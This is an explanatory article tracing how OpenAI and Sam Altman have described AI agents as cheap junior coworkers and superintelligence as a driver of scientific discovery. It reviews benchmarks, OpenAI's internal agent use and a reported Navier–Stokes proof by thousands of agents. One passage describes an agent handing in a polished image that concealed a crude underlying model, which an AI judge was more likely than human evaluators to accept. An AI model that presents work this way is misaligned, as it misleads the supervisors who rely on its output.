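# OpenAI and Sam Altman on AI agents as coworkers and superintelligence as a source of scientific discovery

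## OpenAI's statements on AGI and superintelligence up to January 2025

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive and one of its founders. OpenAI began in 2015 as a small research lab that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It has published forecasts about the effects of such AI for most of its existence, and Altman has published others on his personal blog. A recurring question in these forecasts is whether AI will matter mostly because there are so many AI workers or because AI can think of things that people cannot.

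Altman and OpenAI have described both AI agents as coworkers and superintelligence as a source of scientific discovery. In the coworker account, AI's main economic effect comes from very large numbers of agents doing ordinary knowledge work, such as writing software or answering customers' questions. Each agent only needs to be as good as a competent employee, because the gain comes from the agents' number and low cost.

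In the discovery account, the main effect comes from new science and technology that people could not have produced as quickly, or at all. The number of AI systems matters less, since a single system that finds a new drug or a better way to build AI can change a great deal.

Both accounts could be true, but the relevant evidence is payrolls and company output for the coworker account, and laboratory results and proofs for the discovery account.

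### Definitions

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with limited supervision. Given a software bug, an agent finds the file, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, whereas a chatbot explains the bug.

AGI means AI that works at human level across many fields, which is close to Altman's (2025) wording in the essay "Three Observations". Altman concedes there that AGI is "a weakly defined term", and OpenAI's own definitions vary. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, defines AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", while the company's founding Charter defines it in terms of work. A system that reasoned brilliantly but could not hold down a job for a month might meet the 2023 definition but not the Charter's.

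Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the most capable people, and OpenAI's wording for it has also changed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* cites an early OpenAI phrase, "vastly smarter than humans". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later defined it more narrowly as systems smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. By 2026 OpenAI's wording was AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI help. This test gets harder to meet as AI improves, because the people in the comparison also get better tools.

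Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes an AI "smart enough to develop its own successor" and compares it to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head. Recursive self-improvement is part of the account of superintelligence as a source of discovery, because what the AI discovers is how to make better AI. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says the whole field might have reason to slow down as it gets closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

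### Work and science in the early texts

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition treats scientific research as only one kind of paid work among many, so a machine that could prove deep theorems but do nothing else would not qualify. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) gave the new definition a more ambitious reading, as a wish to make machines smarter than people.

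*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival definitions of AGI, credits the Charter's definition with tying an abstract debate to a social consequence that people can measure and care about. It also records the objection that economic value is not a cognitive property. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. This vagueness matters because once AI does a task for pennies, the task's market value falls, and it becomes unclear whether it still qualifies.

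*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, takes OpenAI's definition of AGI as evidence of a commercial motive because it describes AI that can replace workers one for one. The definition does describe such AI, but that alone does not establish the motive. Leaked documents later showed OpenAI and its investor Microsoft using a "$100 billion definition of AGI", according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). The threshold mattered to both companies because Microsoft's rights under their agreement did not extend to AGI.

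By 2021, Altman was predicting that AI would first do people's work and much later make scientific discoveries. In a passage from his essay "Moore's Law for Everything", which John Clark (2023) copied to a mailing list, he wrote that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions within ten. In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries. He expected a "recursive loop of innovation", in which smart machines help people make smarter machines, to speed up the whole process.

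Altman described the AI worker more concretely in April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL·E 2, a program that makes images from written descriptions. In *DALL•E 2*, a blog post on the launch, he presented the program as an example of a new way to use computers, in which a person says what they want and the computer does it. He could imagine that, once this worked for complex tasks, an "AI office worker" would take requests in ordinary language, as a human does. He expected AI to create many jobs and improve others by taking over the boring parts, but also to make some jobs "not very relevant". He pictured people being limited by their ideas, because the machine would supply the skill.

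*AI for the Next Era*, an early interview with the venture capital firm Greylock, has the opposite emphasis. In it, Altman described what he called the biggest systemic mistake in people's thinking about AI. Some people, he said, accepted that language models work and would make intelligence very cheap, yet still believed the models would only repeat what others had done and add nothing to human knowledge. That view is nearly the coworker account without the discovery account.

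In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI envisioned AGI "turbocharging the global economy" and helping to find new scientific knowledge. It called AI that can accelerate science a special case, "perhaps more impactful than everything else", because an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition started slowly, it would probably end quickly. OpenAI said it preferred a slower transition because that would be easier to make safe.

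### Superintelligence measured against a corporation

In May 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international body to inspect the most powerful AI, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear programmes. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) defines superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and match the output of one of the biggest corporations of 2023.

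That sentence combines expert skill, which is how well an AI does a task, with a corporation's output, which is how much work gets done. Large corporations get so much done mainly by employing many people, few of whom are world-class experts. An AI system far above expert level might produce less than a mid-sized firm if it ran on scarce and costly machines, while a million AI agents of average ability might match a giant corporation. The founders did not say which of the two measurements makes a system superintelligent, or why AI should reach both levels at the same time.

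The benefits they listed are also closer to the coworker account. They saw early examples of a better world in education, creative work and personal productivity, and expected "astonishing" economic growth. The text does not mention scientific discovery by name, although it is about AI far beyond AGI and OpenAI had called science perhaps the most important case a few months earlier.

### Who uses the AI, and in what order

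OpenAI changed its mind about who would put its AI to work on discoveries. In May 2024 it released GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to aloud, and made it free to use in ChatGPT. Altman wrote in a post on the launch that OpenAI had first expected to create AI and use it to produce "all sorts of benefits for the world", but that it now looked as though OpenAI would create the AI and other people would use it to make things that benefit everyone.

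The original plan suits a laboratory that keeps a powerful AI system and uses it on hard problems, whereas the revised plan suits a company that sells or gives away tools. Customers can use those tools to cure a disease as well as to clear an inbox, so the revised plan leaves room for both discovery and AI workers. But it makes the benefits depend on what millions of customers want done, and much of that is ordinary work.

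Two months later a ranking of capabilities came out. OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days afterwards on the word of a company spokesperson, according to PYMNTS. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording from a document that Bloomberg reproduced:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language.
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving.
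3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were at the first level and "on the cusp" of the second. PYMNTS adds that an agent at the third level could spend several days acting on a user's behalf.

Agents therefore come before innovators, as in Altman's 2021 timetable. The level above innovators is the organization, which is again defined by how much work AI can do and resembles the corporation in the 2023 forecast. The reports also differ on how much inventing the fourth level requires. Axios describes AI that aids in invention, which leaves a person in charge. PYMNTS describes AI that develops innovations itself, and only this version clearly matches the account of AI as a source of discovery.

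OpenAI's scale of AI progress has no separate level for AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, compared the scale with the Charter's definition of AGI and asked where AGI was. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's "Human Level"*, objected that the upper levels already describe superintelligence, although Bloomberg had presented the scale as one of human-level AI. The objection is a good one for the fifth level, AI that can do the work of an organization, because no single person can do that. It is weaker for the fourth level, AI that can help with invention, because people invent things all the time.

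### "The Intelligence Age"

In September 2024, Altman published the essay "The Intelligence Age" on his personal blog, writing that superintelligence may arrive "in a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days is just under fourteen. Measured from the essay's publication, that range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038, though Altman wrote that it might take longer.

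The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* summarises the essay as predicting personal assistants, tailored education and help with healthcare soon, and eventually AI that makes scientific discoveries on its own. According to VentureBeat, the essay also predicts that each person will have their own team of virtual experts. Altman was reassuring about employment, writing that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think".

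Altman expected far larger rewards later. He wrote that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics" would in time become commonplace. Only the last of these is strictly a discovery. A space colony also needs rockets, energy and a great deal of construction, and Altman did say that progress would require both nearly limitless intelligence to generate ideas and abundant energy to carry them out. His only explanation of how AI would get from being a good assistant to completing physics is the general claim that it gets better with scale.

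Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) found the essay enthusiastic but short on specifics. It also pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly about to raise some $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which gave Altman a strong incentive to describe how valuable AI could become. That incentive cannot explain the whole forecast, because Altman had been predicting AI-made discoveries and machines that help build smarter machines since at least 2021.

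### "Reflections"

In early January 2025, Altman published "Reflections", which mostly looks back at ChatGPT's first two years and at his brief dismissal by the board in November 2023. Near the end, two consecutive paragraphs discuss the future, one covering AI agents as coworkers and the other superintelligence as a source of scientific discovery.

In the first, Altman writes that OpenAI is now confident it knows how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He then writes that in 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change the output of companies. If the traditional understanding is the Charter's, the two sentences are closely related, since agents that do paid work are a first step towards machines that do most of it. The forecast can be checked against what companies produce in 2025. However, Altman says only that the change "may" happen, and he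 is writing about the first agents, so the forecast does not commit him to AGI in 2025. The paragraph ends with the importance of putting good tools in people's hands, a point also made in the GPT-4o post.

In the second paragraph, Altman turns "beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He says OpenAI loves its current products but is "here for the glorious future". In his view, superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery and innovation well beyond what people can manage alone, and so increase abundance. He gives no date for superintelligence, but is "pretty confident" that everyone will see what OpenAI sees within the next few years. He admits that this sounds like science fiction for now.

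The two paragraphs give a date for agents and a purpose for superintelligence, but both use the word "tools", and in both people remain the users. Altman expressed the same view on a podcast released on 6 January, Fortune (2025) reported. He said that the whole economy would eventually transform and that people would find new jobs, as they always had, while figuring out what to ask would matter more than figuring out the answer. If he is right, people will still choose the problems even after AI has become better than they are at solving them.

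"Reflections" does not explain how agents that change a company's output would lead to machines that outdo scientists, and the connection is not obvious. One possible link is agents that do AI research. OpenAI had described AGI accelerating its own progress two years before, but Altman did not make that argument here. He devoted an essay to agents five weeks later, "Three Observations", and one to superintelligence in June 2025, "The Gentle Singularity".

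## AI agents as coworkers: the argument of "Three Observations"

"Three Observations", which Altman published on 9 February 2025, discusses agents at much greater length than "Reflections" and gives economic reasons for expecting them to matter. Altman makes three claims about the cost and value of AI, then asks the reader to imagine a million copies of a junior colleague.

### Intelligence, cost and value

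A model's intelligence, Altman writes, roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly data and computing power. As a formula:

I = a + b log₁₀ R

Here I is intelligence, R is resources, and a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in R raises I by the same amount, b. If a developer goes from spending $100 million to spending $1 billion, its model's intelligence rises by b, and raising it by b again takes $10 billion. Altman presents this as good news because the gains are predictable and he sees no limit to how much developers can spend on them, but the formula also means that costs rise steeply.

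Altman also says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. As evidence, he says the price per token, the small chunk of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold yearly fall would come to only about 32-fold over eighteen months. The price in his example fell much faster than that, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a yearly rate.

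Altman compares this with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. He does not work out how far apart the two rates end up, but the sum is simple. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 agents today and never changes its budget:

| Years later | Agents if the cost falls tenfold a year | Agents if the cost halves every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 1,600 |
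| 2 | 100,000 | about 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 |

Altman hopes that anyone in 2035 will be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. The rate at which he says AI costs are falling would roughly achieve this for a person who could afford one human-level agent at the start. After ten years of tenfold falls, the same money would buy ten billion agents, which is more than the number of people alive.

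The claim about value is the hardest to assess. Altman writes that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and he therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

Suppose value grew only exponentially, so that each step of intelligence multiplied it by the same number. Each step also multiplies spending by ten, so value would be a fixed power of spending, V = kRᵖ. If a step triples value, p is about 0.48, and investors who put in ten times the money get three times the value. If a step multiplies value by ten, p is 1 and value keeps pace with spending. Altman's conclusion about investment needs something like super-exponential growth, in which the multiplier itself keeps rising and eventually passes ten wherever it starts.

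Altman cites scaling laws for his observation about intelligence and token prices for the one about cost, but he gives no evidence for the one about value. Measuring how value changes with intelligence would be hard, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Value to society also differs from revenue for the company that spends the money. A vaccine can be worth far more to the public than its maker earns from it, and investors will look mainly at the earnings.

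### More workers or smarter workers

Falling prices support the coworker account because they increase the number of agents without making any of them smarter. The scaling formula and the claim about value are reasons to build smarter AI, which is closer to the discovery account.

A company with ten times as much computing power could run ten times as many agents or use a model that is one step more intelligent. The extra agents would raise output about tenfold at best, and by less if the work is hard to divide. The smarter model is the better choice if one step of intelligence multiplies value by more than ten, but Altman has no evidence of how large that multiple is.

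In "Three Observations", Altman imagines a software engineering agent that can eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. He asks the reader to think of it as a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker", then to imagine 1,000 or a million of them, and then such agents in every field of knowledge work.

Altman writes that the agent "will not have the biggest new ideas", will need a great deal of human supervision, and will be surprisingly bad at some things. The need for supervision is the most serious of these limits for an argument that relies on large numbers of agents. If each agent took up one hour of a person's eight-hour day, a million agents would need 125,000 supervisors, and one person could manage only eight agents even if the agents cost nothing. If each agent needed only five minutes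 a day, about 10,400 supervisors could manage the million. Reducing the supervision needed would require more reliable agents, not just cheaper tokens.

Altman also expects scientific progress to become much faster, and the essay says this effect "may surpass everything else". A million junior agents without big ideas could speed up science by running analyses and writing code, as OpenAI's later plan for an automated research intern assumes. But Altman does not explain how they would have an effect that large, and the essay describes only office work in detail.

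Altman expects the social effects to be gradual at first, with people in 2025 mostly spending their time as they had in 2024. But he warns that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and may need early intervention. This worry follows from his view of agents as coworkers, because if software does an employee's work, money once spent on wages can go to whoever owns the software and the computers. As one remedy, he is willing to consider a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. OpenAI returned to the problem in an industrial policy paper in April 2026.

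### Prices in 2026

The best models were still not cheap in late 2026. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In November, Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth, to $8 and $40. Both prices are consistent with Altman's claim, which is about the cost of a fixed level of ability. But if only the newest models are good enough for a job, an employer has to pay their prices.

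The price of a token is also a poor guide to the price of finished work. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, compares costs on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough to merge into a real project. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token but averaged $12.82 per task at its highest effort setting, for nearly the same score.

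When Anthropic ran Fable at its highest setting, the cost rose to $44.70 per task and the model scored lower than it had at a cheaper setting. This is some evidence against Altman's view that spending any amount of money brings continuous gains, although his claim covers training as well as running a model, and this is a single test.

### Tests of paid work

OpenAI built GDPval, a test of economically useful work, in 2025. It covers 44 occupations in nine industries, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped write the 1,320 tasks, whose outputs include documents, slides and spreadsheets. Graders compare a model's work with a human expert's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

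According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, GPT-4o scored 13.7% and GPT-5 scored nearly three times that. In later results, the top model reached about 74%. Taken alone, these scores would suggest that AI agents had surpassed the junior coworker Altman described.

GDPval tests separate tasks, however, and a job also involves working out what needs doing and dealing with the response. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, took the 2025 scores to mean that people could hand over some of their work and spend the time on more valuable things, which is a more modest conclusion than that AI could replace them.

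OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra contain no GDPval score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which rates models against each other, so its ratings don't show how close a model is to a human expert. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons under the usual formula for such ratings. Astra also took far fewer turns per task (24, compared with 45 for Sol), so it may have done less work on each one.

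*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test. It has 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

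Scores then rose quickly. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, which helped make the index, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic published a table with GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The best score had gone from six projects to about a hundred in thirteen months. Better software around the models probably explains some of the rise. The testers for the update, for example, added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved.

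One failure shows why supervision takes so much work. A project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been based on was crude and untextured. A supervisor who looked only at the picture would have approved it. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the share that human evaluators accepted.

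Failed attempts also cost money. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so at a 15.8% success rate each accepted project could cost as much as $950 in computing. The professionals had charged $633 on average. An employer who knew in advance which projects the agent could handle would spend far less, but that is difficult to predict. Altman described his imagined engineer by the length of task it could manage, but length was a bad predictor of success on this index, where the agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They finished some coding work in minutes but could not transcribe music.

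The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client. It also leaves out back-end software development, because evaluators cannot easily judge it on the web platform they use, so it misses a good part of the occupation Altman chose as his example. Agents in the index also work without human help, whereas the coworker Altman describes gets plenty. Even with a score of 20.8%, an agent could save a person time on a much larger share of projects.

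Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) ran a smaller trial, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which they gave models the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average under the group's grading criteria. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. These results roughly match Altman's description of a useful junior whose work someone else has to finish.

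### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has also measured how much its own staff use agents, in particular Codex, which began as a coding tool and now handles other office work. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), Codex produced less than 10% of the average employee's AI-generated tokens up to August 2025. By June 2026 it produced more than 85%, and every department, including Legal and Recruiting, used Codex as its main AI tool.

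Across the company, Codex produced 99.8% of output tokens. The company-wide figure is higher because heavy users count for more in it, and because an agent working for hours generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question. The heaviest 1% of daily users each regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread over several agents at once. That equals the work of seven or eight full-time colleagues, which is a lot for one person to direct but far fewer than 1,000.

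OpenAI also estimated how long a person would need to do the work that individual customers give Codex. In May 2026, 70.2% of sampled users made at least one request estimated to take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% made one estimated to take more than eight hours. An AI model made these estimates from transcripts, and OpenAI advises treating them as directional rather than exact.

All of this measures how much work people hand to agents, not whether the work was any good, how long people spent checking it, or whether OpenAI got more done as a result. OpenAI's staff are also unusual because they get the tools early and cheaply, and many of them know how the tools work.

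### Selling AI coworkers

By 2026 OpenAI was also selling agents to businesses as coworkers, through a platform called Frontier that companies use to build, deploy and manage agents across their departments. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, published that April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Dresser (2026), told customers that they wanted "AI coworkers" that know the company's context and work under the right permissions. She named Oracle, State Farm and Uber among Frontier's users. Business customers brought in more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and she expected that share to equal the consumer share by the end of the year.

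Dresser's revenue figure shows that companies will pay, but it covers everything OpenAI sells to businesses, not only agents. Frontier connects agents to a company's records and controls what they may do. A new human employee also needs this access and these limits before being useful. Altman's three claims do not cover this work. Dresser described a "capability overhang", in which models can already do far more than most people and companies use them for.

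### Whether capability leads to use

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that this gap will close slowly. In Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argues from the history of technologies such as electricity. Someone discovers a principle, others turn it into products, early users try them, and finally organisations rearrange themselves around the new tool. A laboratory advance speeds up the early stages but may do little for the last one.

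In the abstract of a talk two months earlier, published by SUPost (2026), Narayanan wrote that the real bottlenecks lie "downstream of capabilities" and that AI's effects will unfold over decades. He compares the scale of those effects to that of the industrial revolution. He disagrees with Altman about the step from cheap agents to agents in every field. Altman's argument for that step is that lower prices lead to much more use. But a hospital or law firm might get its agents for free and still need years to decide who is responsible for their mistakes.

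The best reply is that companies are adopting agents much faster than they adopted electricity. Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at OpenAI's business customers grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and 26-fold in marketing, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). By June, Codex was producing 64% of those customers' combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT. Some of the growth rates are so high because hardly any lawyers used Codex in February. Even so, agents had spread well beyond software engineering within months.

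The same publication contains the best evidence for Narayanan's argument. In January 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers by usage generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers, and by June the ratio was 8.3. All these firms can buy the same models at similar prices, so differences in AI capability cannot explain why the gap tripled. OpenAI itself suggests that access may not be enough, and that firms also need training, shared ways of working and well-organised data.

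These figures support the view that the tools are spreading fast while work is being reorganised around them slowly, which both Altman and Narayanan can accept. Token counts don't show whether agents have materially changed what companies produce, as Altman had said they might in 2025. Narayanan allows that a sudden break with past patterns, such as recursive self-improvement, could overturn his framework. He takes the possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

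## AI that makes discoveries: the argument of "The Gentle Singularity"

Recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan accepts could overturn his forecast, is central to "The Gentle Singularity". Altman published the essay on 10 June 2025, four months after "Three Observations". It opens with the claims that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. The essay no longer describes agents as junior coworkers and concentrates on science, which Altman calls the biggest driver of progress overall.

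### From faster science to faster AI

Altman writes that some scientists already report being two or three times as productive as they were before AI. He thinks perhaps nothing about advanced AI matters as much as its use in AI research, where it may help find better algorithms or new kinds of computing hardware. These discoveries would produce better AI, which would speed up the research again. Altman argues that if AI makes it possible to do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", progress will be much faster.

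In this loop, people still use AI tools to find insights that help them build better AI. Altman calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from an AI that rewrites its own code with nobody involved.

He also describes two feedback loops. In the first, revenue from AI pays for more data centres, which run more AI. In the second, if people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could dig up minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centres. Once machines build the data centres, Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity.

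This kind of loop can speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly discoveries get harder to make. Suppose each improvement in AI doubles the speed of research. If each improvement also takes three times as much research as the last, it will take one and a half times as long to find, and the loop will slow down. If it takes only one and a half times as much research, it will take three quarters as long, and the loop will speed up. The essay contains no estimate of how quickly discoveries get harder, and its only evidence of a speed-up is what scientists have told Altman about their own productivity.

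In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman writes that agents that do "real cognitive work" had already arrived in 2025. He expects that systems that can work out novel insights will likely follow in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027. By 2035, he suggests, people might solve high-energy physics one year and start colonising space the next.

### Targets for 2026 and 2028

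In an October 2025 livestream, Altman and Pachocki announced two research targets for OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The company planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. Altman also expected AI to make small discoveries in 2026 and perhaps big ones in 2028. The following March, Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the autonomous researcher had become the company's "North Star", and that Pachocki pictured a whole research laboratory inside a data centre.

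OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the intern target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the milestone, wrote the definition and judged the result, so Fortune (2026) described it as a success by the company's "own metrics".

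The definition closely matches the software engineer in "Three Observations", who could handle tasks of up to a couple of days with plenty of supervision. OpenAI uses the junior coworker for AI research and measures that use in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent running time. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As recently as May, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

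Running time measures input, but OpenAI also has some evidence about output. Among researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person was the highest since OpenAI's records began in January 2025, although they also had more computing power. Fewer researchers were asking other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, from deciding what to study to reporting the findings. Code made up the largest share in January. By August, technical help and monitoring training runs had grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. Token counts probably understate planning, since a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, but OpenAI says separately that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

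Over the previous six months, people had also stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition of an intern. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures. It does not estimate how much faster its AI is improving as a result, and Altman's loop depends on that speedup.

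### The Navier–Stokes proof

Two days later OpenAI published much more impressive evidence. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them for aircraft and forecasters for weather. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly under these equations, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Such a breakdown is called a singularity, or blowup. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

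OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that blowup can happen. A smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching long and thin and spinning ever faster, while its total energy stays finite. The hard part is making the terms in the equations grow enormous and still cancel so exactly that the force remains smooth.

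OpenAI started the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra and gave different versions of each open problem to separate groups of agents. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to prove that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

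Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that the total blew up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough to meet the terms of the prize, a problem the AI solved.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been extending the same strategy with several companies' AI models. About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex and says OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether its model had trained on them, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its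 agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, told Wired that the company had not used the pair's prompt or proofs to prompt its models, Live Science reports.

The dispute affects how much of the discovery can be credited to the AI. It also matters for OpenAI's plan, since 2024, to let other people make discoveries with its tools. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that researchers need to know whether they can safely use a lab's AI on unpublished work.

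### Ten thousand agents or one better mind

The Navier–Stokes result fits the coworker account surprisingly well. Ten thousand agents running for the full 88 hours would have done 110,000 agent-workdays, or about 440 years of work for one person, but the true figure is lower because many joined partway through. People chose the problem, divided up the agents and carried ideas between groups, much as the managers of a large laboratory would. The agents were finishing a programme that two mathematicians had started.

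But OpenAI launched the effort partly because its new model was so much better than the last. It is hard to believe that any number of Altman's junior engineers would have solved a problem that had defeated experts for decades. The Euler proof is the best evidence that the model's quality mattered, because it took only about 100 agents and a little over two days. A proper test would give the same problem to 10,000 copies of a weaker model and to a few copies of the new one, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. The proof most likely needed both a model that could take a difficult idea further than its inventors had and enough copies to try many routes at once.

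Bubeck put the computing cost of the work at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, Live Science reports. The 300 billion output tokens used across all the problems OpenAI tried would also cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Noam Brown, a research scientist at the company, called the work a "very expensive process" but added that such costs tend to fall, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

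It was one of several such successes. In May, an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem about points in a plane. In October, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily in November to prove Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026 therefore came true, and his expectation of only small discoveries that year was too cautious, at least for mathematics.

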